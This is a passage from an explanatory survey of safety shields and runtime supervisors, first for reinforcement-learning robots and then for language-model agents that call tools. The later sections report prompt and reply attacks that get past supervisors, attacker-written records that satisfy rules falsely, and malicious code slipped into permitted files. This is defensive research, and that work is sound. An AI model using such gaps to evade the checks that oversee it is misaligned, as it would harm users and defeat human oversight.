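The team's new Python library, TempestPy, removes most of the first barrier. The user supplies a PRISM file, a query and a threshold. In one example, the query is for the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and the threshold is 0.05. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. The threshold only determines which actions count as safe, so an engineer can try several without repeating the calculation. Two ready-made wrappers then apply the shield through Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning programs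 and environments. One masks unsafe actions and the other replaces them.

To address the second barrier, the team built MiniGridSafe, which extends a popular library of grid worlds. Users can add slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other actors that patrol a route or follow the agent. MiniGridSafe generates the PRISM model from the environment's definition, so the two match by construction and the user doesn't need translation code either. If there are other actors, the model is a game in which they act as opponents.

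This is good evidence that the tools remove specific pieces of work, but it doesn't show how many hours they save. The researchers report no synthesis times and did not time people working with and without the tools. Both demonstrations use small grids, where the model, which is the hardest part, is already available.

### What the tools leave to the engineer

Outside MiniGridSafe, the engineer still has to write the model, which the researchers call a "formidable challenge". TempestPy also needs a translation function, Python code that takes an observation and returns a value for every variable in the model. For a warehouse robot, the observation might contain its position, speed, battery level and destination. If the model has 40-centimetre cells and leaves out the battery level and destination, the function drops those two values and converts a position of 3.27 metres to cell 8, counting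 from zero.

A small mistake in this function can cancel the guarantee. Suppose the model has speeds in steps of 0.5 metres per second, and the function rounds 1.4 down to 1.0. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s², the shield allows 25 centimetres for stopping, but the robot needs 49. The function should round speeds up, and someone has to test that it does so for every sensor reading that matters.

An abstraction can be much simpler than the environment. In Alshiekh and colleagues' driving example, four numbers describe the car's position and heading, but the shield uses only which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. They argue that the effort of building an abstraction is "well-spent" because their shields made learning safe and often faster. They did not measure that effort, and their grid worlds came with exact models.

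Large general-purpose AI models may reduce the work of writing specifications. Zheng and colleagues expect them to propose abstractions, extract requirements from documents and point out missing assumptions. But engineers would still have to check that each generated specification is consistent, can be satisfied by some behaviour, traces back to a real requirement and agrees with how the system behaves. The saving could be large for a model of a simple grid and small for a machine whose behaviour nobody has measured, because engineers would still have to measure it.

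### Computing the shield

Synthesizing a shield takes little time for small problems. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues computed each of their reported shields in 2 seconds or less on a desktop processor. The time depends on the rule and the abstraction, not on the learner's complexity. Shi and colleagues' shield programs took an average of 112 seconds to compute across eight control systems, compared with 337 seconds for an older method. Their synthesis time stayed fairly stable as the policies grew from 0.4 million to 7 million neurons.

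The number of variables matters far more. If each variable in an abstraction has ten values, six variables give a million states and ten variables give ten billion. TempestPy uses explicit-state methods, which process every state separately, so it suits only small state spaces. Its developers plan to add symbolic methods, which can describe many states with one formula.

Brorholt and colleagues report how long it took to compute shields for three continuous systems that they divided into cells: the bouncing ball, the pole on a cart, and a satellite that circles a central point and must avoid several obstacles. For each system, they computed one shield from the original quantities and another from quantities that fit the motion better.

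| System and quantities | Cells | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite, two position coordinates | 176,400 | 2 min 41 s |
| Satellite, angle and distance from the centre | 27,300 | 10 s |
| Ball, height and speed | 520,000 | 19 min |
| Ball, energy and speed | 650 | 1.3 s |
| Pole, angle and rate of turn | 900 | 0.5 s |
| Pole, angle and a fitted quantity | 400 | 0.2 s |

Computing the original ball shield took 19 minutes, or about 2.2 milliseconds per cell. At that rate, a million cells would take 37 minutes and ten billion would take more than eight months. The computation was this fast partly because it only sampled points in each cell. A method guaranteed to find every reachable state took 41 hours.

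The shorter times don't include the work of finding better quantities. For the ball, energy and speed work well, but energy and height produce a shield that marks every cell unsafe. Energy and height determine how fast the ball is moving but not whether it is going up or down. An engineer who tried that pair first would have to work out what went wrong and start again, which could take much longer than the 19 minutes of computing the better pair saves.

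Synthesis time can also rise sharply after a small change in the requirements. Cano and colleagues computed shields on a laptop for a simulated vehicle with limits on its speed, acceleration and higher-order rates of change. On a 540-by-120 grid, their level-by-level method took 24 seconds and 883 megabytes of memory, because the lower-level limits had ruled out about 90% of the cases. When they raised the top forward speed from 12 to 16 cells per step and loosened some limits, the lower levels ruled out almost nothing and the method did not finish within a minute.

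A better algorithm can greatly reduce the time and memory needed to compute a shield. With five limits on a 20-by-20 grid, the basic method needed 53 seconds and 4.7 gigabytes, while the level-by-level method needed 2.5 seconds and 132 megabytes. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* also saves time by splitting the model into connected parts and computing their shields in parallel.

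Engineers can avoid computing a large safe set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) trains a backup policy to bring the machine quickly and safely into a small region around a resting state. At each step, a filter simulates this backup and applies barrier conditions along its path. The engineer has to certify only the small region and the simple controller that holds the machine there. The method worked on a simulated drone with ten state variables, but it requires accurate equations of motion and the training of two policies, first the backup and then the task policy.

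### The delay at each step

A supervisor that is easy to build can still run too slowly to be practical. The following measurements come from different computers and tasks, so they show the range of delays but can't be used to rank the methods.

Yun and colleagues ran their filter on a simple steered vehicle and the ten-variable drone. Heck and colleagues measured how long their shields took to answer a query in small grid worlds. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter for a robot arm whose policy turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In *Shield-Loco* (2026), a predictive filter adjusts where a real four-legged robot places its feet. *CrossSafe* (2026) presents a learned filter that evaluates actions using camera images and the robot's own position readings.

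| Supervisor | What the time covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, vehicle | Whole step | 0.34 ms |
| Yun and colleagues, drone | Whole step | 0.62 ms |
| Heck and colleagues, small grids | Query, including the simulator | Under 4 ms |
| *Your Model Already Knows* | Finding objects and correcting the action | 49.3 ms |
| *CrossSafe* | Processing images and robot readings | 59.8 ms |
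| *Shield-Loco*, six steps ahead | Whole optimisation | About 200 ms |
| *Shield-Loco*, eight steps ahead | Whole optimisation | About 400 ms |

When a supervisor has to find obstacles in camera images, perception can take longer than the safety check. The robot-arm filter takes 49.3 milliseconds per command, of which correcting the action takes 11.4. Most of the rest is spent detecting objects, measuring their distance, and identifying which one the robot is supposed to touch. The arm receives 20 commands a second, so the filter uses almost all of the 50 milliseconds between commands.

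The CrossSafe robots receive 25 commands a second, or one every 40 milliseconds. Image and sensor processing alone takes longer than that on the graphics processor the researchers used. Keeping this rate on a real robot would require faster hardware or a smaller network.

Shield-Loco's filter runs on a separate computer connected to the robot by a cable. The robot's walking controller keeps it balanced while the filter calculates, so a delay doesn't make it fall. But at half a metre per second, the robot walks 20 centimetres during a 400-millisecond delay. Looking eight steps ahead instead of six made the filter's corrections gentler but doubled the calculation time.

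Engineers may be tempted to switch off a slow filter after training, and Zhou and colleagues suggest doing so for time-critical uses of their drifting car. As the *Snake* experiment showed, an engineer should first check that the policy stays safe without the filter. Zhou and colleagues' learned planner and filter together needed 3.6 times less computing time on average than a more traditional planner that solves a larger optimisation problem at every step.

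### What end-to-end learning costs instead

An end-to-end policy needs a penalty or cost limit that makes it safe without making it useless, and engineers usually find one by trial and error. Trying five penalties with five random seeds each takes 25 training runs. Zhou and colleagues' training without a filter took 16 hours and 43 minutes. If each run took that long, the search would occupy one computer for more than 17 days.

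Supervised agents may also need penalty tuning, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drones did. But while the supervisor is on, a badly chosen penalty reduces performance rather than safety.

**Failures during training** do no damage in a simulator but are expensive on a real machine. Without a shield, Feng and colleagues' agents crashed between about 90 and 1,000 times per task. A team that trains in a simulator has to build one that is accurate enough, which can take as much work as building an abstraction. The simulator needs more detail than the abstraction because the agent learns the whole task in it, not just how to stay safe.

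Retraining can also be expensive. Shi and colleagues point out that it may be impossible if another company supplies the policy and keeps its parameters private. A shield avoids this problem because it needs only the policy's inputs and outputs.

**Testing** is difficult because no part of an end-to-end policy has a guarantee. Shi and colleagues ran each of their eight unshielded policies 1,000 times. The policy for a line of four cars broke its safety rule in 0.7% of runs, and the policy for a quadcopter did so in 18.2%. Showing that a policy's violation rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 37,000 runs without a violation, by the formula used earlier for rare accidents. Engineers have to repeat the runs after each retraining.

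A supervisor reduces this testing but doesn't end it. Shi and colleagues' shields prevented every violation in the same tests. The shield's simple controller had passed a formal check, but software chose the threshold for switching to it by counting violations in simulated runs, so the result still depends partly on testing. The shields also made the systems slower to settle, from 13.3 steps on average to 23.6, which an engineer would miss by looking only at safety and computing time.

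### Using one supervisor for several tasks

A shield contains no information about the agent's goal, so the same one can serve many tasks. A warehouse robot might deliver parcels, count stock and sweep the floor. If its brakes, sensors and rule about people and shelves are the same in all three jobs, the engineer can reuse the specification, the abstraction and the shield. With end-to-end learning, each policy has to learn to avoid people and shelves, and engineers have to test whether it does.

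Reuse fails when a task changes the facts that the shield depends on. A robot that carries 200 kilograms may need more distance to stop. A robot that pushes boxes needs a rule that permits contact with them. End-to-end teams can reuse work too, for example by starting each new policy from an old one, but they can't assume that the new policy is still safe.

CrossSafe extends reuse to different robots. It trained learned filters on five tasks and tested them on five robot bodies, some of which a given filter had not been trained on. The data began with 20 example runs for each combination of body and task, 500 in total, including collisions. Training took two days on one graphics processor. Such a filter saves engineers from writing a separate model for every robot, but it comes with no proof of safety, so they still have to test it on each body.

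### A break-even example

Suppose a company wants its warehouse robot to do several jobs, and trains it in a simulator the company already has. The figures below are invented and are in working days for one engineer.

| Work | With a supervisor | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Define the safety rule | 6 | 2 |
| Build and validate the abstraction | 24 | 0 |
| Synthesis, translation and integration | 12 | 0 |
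| **Total, once** | **42** | **2** |
| Train and tune each task | 4 | 6 |
| Test each task | 4 | 10 |
| **Total, for each task** | **8** | **16** |

For n tasks, the supervisor costs 42 + 8n days and end-to-end learning costs 2 + 16n. The two are equal when

n = (42 − 2) / (16 − 8) = 5,

at 82 days each. With fewer than five tasks end-to-end learning is cheaper, and with more than five the supervisor is.

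The break-even point depends most on how long the abstraction takes to build. If it takes 72 days instead of 24, the break-even point rises from five tasks to 11. If better software cuts synthesis, translation and integration from 12 days to 4, it falls only to four tasks. A tool like TempestPy therefore helps, but for a complicated machine an easier way to build models would help more.

When training happens on the real robot, crash repairs can make end-to-end learning take longer than using a supervisor. Suppose an unsupervised agent crashes 100 times per task and each crash takes half a day to repair. End-to-end learning then takes 68 days for the first task, compared with 50 for the supervisor, provided that the supervisor prevents the crashes.

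**Changing a rule** takes less work with a supervisor. Suppose the company has three tasks and has spent 66 days on them with a supervisor, or 50 without one. The required distance from people then rises from 30 to 50 centimetres. With a supervisor, the engineer spends 3 days changing the rule and recomputing the shield, plus 2 days per task checking that the policies still work well. Without one, the engineer spends 12 days per task retraining and testing the end-to-end policies. The total is then 75 days with the supervisor and 86 without it.

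**With a new machine**, the supervisor saves less time. If the company fits different motors instead, the engineer has to measure the robot's braking again and correct the abstraction, which takes 12 days, and then spend 4 days on each policy. Each end-to-end policy again takes 12 days. The total is 90 days with the supervisor and 86 with end-to-end learning, so end-to-end learning still takes slightly less time.

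Upkeep also includes noticing when something has changed. Zheng and colleagues recommend giving specifications version numbers and updating them along with the model, training data and operating conditions. If engineers install new motors without updating the abstraction, the shield keeps running, but its guarantee no longer applies. An end-to-end policy can become outdated in the same way.

Real figures for these rows are scarce. Synthesis times and delays are easy to measure, and many papers report them, but they are often the smallest part of the total cost. Neither *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* nor Alshiekh and colleagues' paper reports how long people spent on a model. A convincing comparison would give two teams the same robot and safety target, and record their working hours over several tasks and at least one rule change.

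### Certification

In some industries, a regulator must accept the safety evidence before anyone may use the system. In commercial aviation, according to Hobbs and colleagues, designers must deal with any dangerous failure expected more than once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't show that an end-to-end policy fails less often than that. By the same formula as before, the test would need about 3.7 billion flight hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft more than 400,000 years.

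Hobbs and colleagues see run-time assurance as a "near-term certification path" for controllers that engineers cannot verify directly. The supervisor is generally easier to verify than the main controller because it has no performance goals, and verifying it does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complex. In aviation, the standard ASTM F3269 sets out how to use run-time assurance to limit what complex aircraft functions can do.

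The fighter-jet system Auto GCAS gives some idea of how much work remains even for a simple supervisor. It made 1,670 test recoveries without a failure, but that alone shows only that fewer than about one recovery in 450 fails. Any greater confidence has to come from analyzing the design. Auto GCAS is also a military system that protects aircraft from human error, so its success does not show that a civil regulator would approve a learned policy with a supervisor. Zheng and colleagues still list certification over a system's lifetime as an open problem in 2026.

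Certification also depends on the quality of the policy, even with a supervisor. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. Suppose a policy makes one unsafe proposal in every 1,000 flight hours. To keep accidents to at most one per billion hours, the supervisor may miss at most one unsafe proposal in a million. If the policy makes 100 unsafe proposals an hour, the supervisor may miss at most one in 100 billion. The company would then have to pay for either a far more reliable supervisor, with better sensors and more thorough verification, or training a better policy.

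## Can these supervisors constrain agents built on language models?

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or calling tools (functions such as "cancel this booking"). Developers often train such a model further by reinforcement learning, with rewards for completed tasks. The model writes each tool call as text and ordinary software runs it, so a supervisor can check the call first.

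A robot's supervisor and a software agent's have the same parts, but the contents differ:

| Part | Robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds | Database records, files and earlier calls |
| Action | Motor command | Tool call with its arguments, or a shell command |
| Specification | Forbidden states or a formula | Rules taken from a written policy |
| Model | Equations of motion or possible transitions | Often only a description of each tool |
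| Fallback | Brake, hover or climb | Refuse the call, ask the user or suggest another call |

Refusing a call is usually a safe fallback, because most databases can safely be left unchanged while the agent tries something else. But a refusal can still do harm, for example by leaving a customer without a flight if the supervisor blocks the replacement booking after the agent has cancelled the original.

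A supervisor can check the rule "never delete files outside this folder" exactly, as long as it can tell which files a command would delete. But there is no agreed formal test for "do not mislead the customer". An agent could mislead someone with only true statements, for instance by leaving out a cancellation fee. Engineers can enforce a narrower rule, such as showing the fee before any charge, but an agent could follow that rule and still mislead the customer about something else.

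### Rules for individual calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language in which every rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or make the language model reconsider.

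Researchers tested hand-written rules on a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. Without the rules, the robot carried out between 15% and 79% of the hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories. With them, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took about a millisecond, in runs that averaged almost ten seconds. However, the researchers based the rules on risk descriptions from the benchmark used in the test, so the results don't show how well the rules handle risks the benchmark doesn't describe.

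Fixed rules can also help an agent complete its task. Some tools carry out a forbidden change without reporting an error, and the damaged records can make the task impossible to finish. *Reason Less, Verify More (2026)* addresses this with small Python checks on a tool call's arguments and the database. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report in *NOMOS* that four such checks raised one model's success on airline customer-service tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

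### Turning a written policy into rules

Most company policies are written in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into rules. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to do this and reported a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0% for the household robot. By the usual definitions, the rules rarely stopped a safe action but missed 29% of the unsafe ones. Some rules were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, even to water a plant. Others were too narrow; for example, a rule for protecting system files might cover only the files named in the examples.

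Yu and colleagues have a language model propose rules and ordinary software check whether each rule can work. About 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop had structural defects. For example, the shop's policy required agents to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the ones that identify customers, so no conversation could proceed. The software repaired the rule by exempting those tools.

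A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. A telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model's rule reversed this and blocked payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

With the final rules, the share of data-changing calls that broke the encoded policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent made only 116 data-changing calls, down from 353, but it was more likely to succeed on all of several attempts at the same task. Each rule check took microseconds. With a language model checking every data-changing call instead, the simulations took 74% longer.

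*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical proof. A language model writes the policy as a Python function, along with the conditions it must meet. Software tests the function, and a program verifier then tries to prove that it meets those conditions. Someone still has to confirm that the conditions match the user's intent.

The proof also doesn't cover the function's arguments, which another language model fills in at run time after reading the agent's data. If the function allows only doctors to open a record and the model mistakes a nurse for a doctor, the function will let the nurse open it despite the proof. In the team's tests, attacks had already stopped succeeding before the verification step, so the results don't show how much the proof added.

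### Looking ahead as a shield does

Checking one tool call against a rule may not show that the call makes a later violation unavoidable. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by solving a game, much as a robot's shield does. Language models translate a procedural manual into temporal logic, and an algorithm turns that logic into a game in which the agent's moves are tool calls.

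In the travel example, the agent must check the distance before booking, must not book a flight for a trip under 500 kilometres, and must finish with a confirmed booking. The solution marks calls that break a rule immediately or make a violation unavoidable. It also marks calls that make progress, such as checking the distance. A separate solver checks each call's arguments, because a flight may be allowed in economy class but not in business class.

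The supervisor can deliver its decisions as text or by masking. The text version resembles post-shielding. It refuses a bad call and explains what to do instead. The masking version resembles pre-shielding, but it blocks tokens, the small pieces in which a language model writes a call. Safe and unsafe tool names may begin with the same token, so the supervisor blocks a token in a tool's name only if every name it could lead to is unsafe. It still checks the finished call, because arguments that are acceptable separately may be forbidden together.

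The table shows the percentage of 51 banking tasks in which all five attempts succeeded.

| Agent's model | No supervisor | Text | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 76 | 43 |
| Qwen3 | 37 | 80 | 63 |
| Qwen3.6 | 82 | 90 | 84 |
| Gemma 4 | 33 | 80 | 67 |

The gain was largest for the weakest model. Text advice worked better than masking in these tests, but in another set Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to follow the advice and benefited more from masking. Anand and colleagues report a negligible delay. Only a strong language model could translate the manual reliably, and the researchers don't guarantee that the translation is correct.

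*ProbGuard (2025)* looks ahead in another way, by learning a Markov chain, a table of transition probabilities, from an agent's past runs. The supervisor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. The method bounds the error from limited data, but past runs may not represent how the agent behaves after its tools or language model change.

### Fixed rules or another model's judgement?

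Some checks require an interpretation, such as whether a message contains private information. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use language models for many of these decisions. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents, and a learning algorithm gives each rule a weight. When the agent proposes an action, models and other tools work out which facts hold. The supervisor then allows the action if

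P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε,

where each P measures how well that choice fits the weighted rules, and the user sets ε. Chen and colleagues took the idea of comparing the two from control barrier functions. But a barrier filter's guarantee comes from a model of the machine's motion, while this calculation uses learned weights and facts that a model may get wrong.

On recorded web tasks, the supervisor classified about 91% of runs correctly and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe ones, taking 31 to 34 seconds per run. Asking GPT-4o directly took about 6 seconds and was right about 75% of the time. In live tests on the software-development site GitLab, the supervisor raised the share of completed tasks that followed the policy from 22.8% to 50.7%.

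Other supervisors are language models trained to judge actions. *StepGuard (2026)* reports that some existing ones block too much and others too little. Its training method gives more weight to whichever kind of action the model judges less accurately.

Miculicich and colleagues compared their verified function with a language model that judged compliance directly. For an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both cut the average success rate of attacks from 51.9% to zero. The agent completed 63.3% of its tasks with the verified function and 40.2% with the judge. Much of that advantage may come from how the supervisor responded to violations, because the same function gave very different results with different responses:

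| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

An agent given only an explanation could still carry out the unsafe action. Explaining and also blocking the call prevented this, while still helping the agent find another way to finish.

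A supervisor can combine fixed rules with a language model's judgement. In *ActGov (2026)*, fixed rules determine the decision, and the model only supplies specific facts, such as whether an email address came from the user or from an untrusted message. This limited role makes the model's errors easier to trace, but they can still lead to wrong decisions.

The source of a fact matters even when no model interprets it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents (2026)* points out that rules about earlier events may depend on records that an attacker can write to. Yu and colleagues' supervisor accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming the user agreed.

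### A safe call can have unsafe consequences

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote a supervisor in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. They proved that the supervisor allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal rules, whatever has happened before. The guarantee holds only if the information from the database is accurate and every call that matters passes through the supervisor. The proof doesn't establish that the rules cover everything in the original policy.

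On customer-service tasks, unsupervised agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, while supervised agents carried out none. When the supervisor explained its refusals, task success was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without supervision, a difference that was not statistically significant. A language model acting as judge still found policy violations in 6.5% of the supervised runs, down from 9.7%. Some were breaches of requirements that the formal rules left out, and others were the judge's mistakes.

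The supervisor also can't prevent harm in the agent's written replies. In customer-service and travel tests, attacks that relied on the reply succeeded in 30.2% of supervised runs and 41.0% of unsupervised ones. Some medical attacks could succeed simply by getting the agent to ignore a patient's allergies in its advice.

Very strict permissions can make an agent look safer than it would be in normal use. In another test, Sankar and colleagues mostly let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but many of these agents were safe because they could do very little, and the success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

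**Shell commands** are harder to check because their text may not reveal what they will do. For example, a command that runs a script could delete files or send data over the internet. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. Its supervisor records which files the command reads or changes and holds the command's network requests until the rules allow them. If a command breaks a rule, the supervisor discards the file changes and any requests it is still holding.

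A supervisor that labels files can track information across several commands. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and tries the same upload again. The supervisor allows the first upload and blocks the second, because it labelled the report confidential when the agent copied the inventory. This supervisor can try a command and then undo it, although it can't take back a network request once it has let it through. A robot's supervisor has to rely on a prediction because it can't undo a real movement.

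Sistla and colleagues replayed 344 harmful and 1,590 harmless runs from two sets of programming and system-administration tasks. They compared their supervisor with Auto Mode, a language-model checker for the coding agent Claude Code.

| Supervisor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to observed effects | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
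| Auto Mode, given the same rules | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Fixed rules did better at blocking harm, but the test favoured them. The team included only runs whose actions the supervisor could observe and interpret, and refined the rules using runs from the benchmarks. The rules also caused some unnecessary blocks. For example, searching a whole disk opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents, and the supervisor treats those files as read.

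Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content. For example, an agent might put malicious code in a file it has permission to edit. Detecting this requires understanding the code, so they suggest adding a language-model classifier. Any guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

### Deployment and training

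All these results come from supervising agents that were already trained. They show that a supervisor can reduce violations during use, but not what an agent would learn if the supervisor were active during training. The shields in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* restrict agents during training, but those agents move through small grid worlds.

Some of this work uses reinforcement learning to train the supervisor rather than the agent. *ToolSafe (2026)* describes a language model that judges tool calls and gives the agent feedback. Training this model with reinforcement learning alone worked better on varied agent runs than first training it on examples. *StepGuard* also describes a supervisor trained partly by reinforcement learning. Neither result shows whether the agent would learn to propose safer calls.

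The masking version from Anand and colleagues could in principle restrict a language model during training, because it changes the probabilities before the model chooses a token. With the text version, engineers would have to decide how to record refused calls, as they do when a supervisor overrides a robot's action. Anand and colleagues used both versions only after training, so their results don't show whether a model trained with either one would learn to rely on it.
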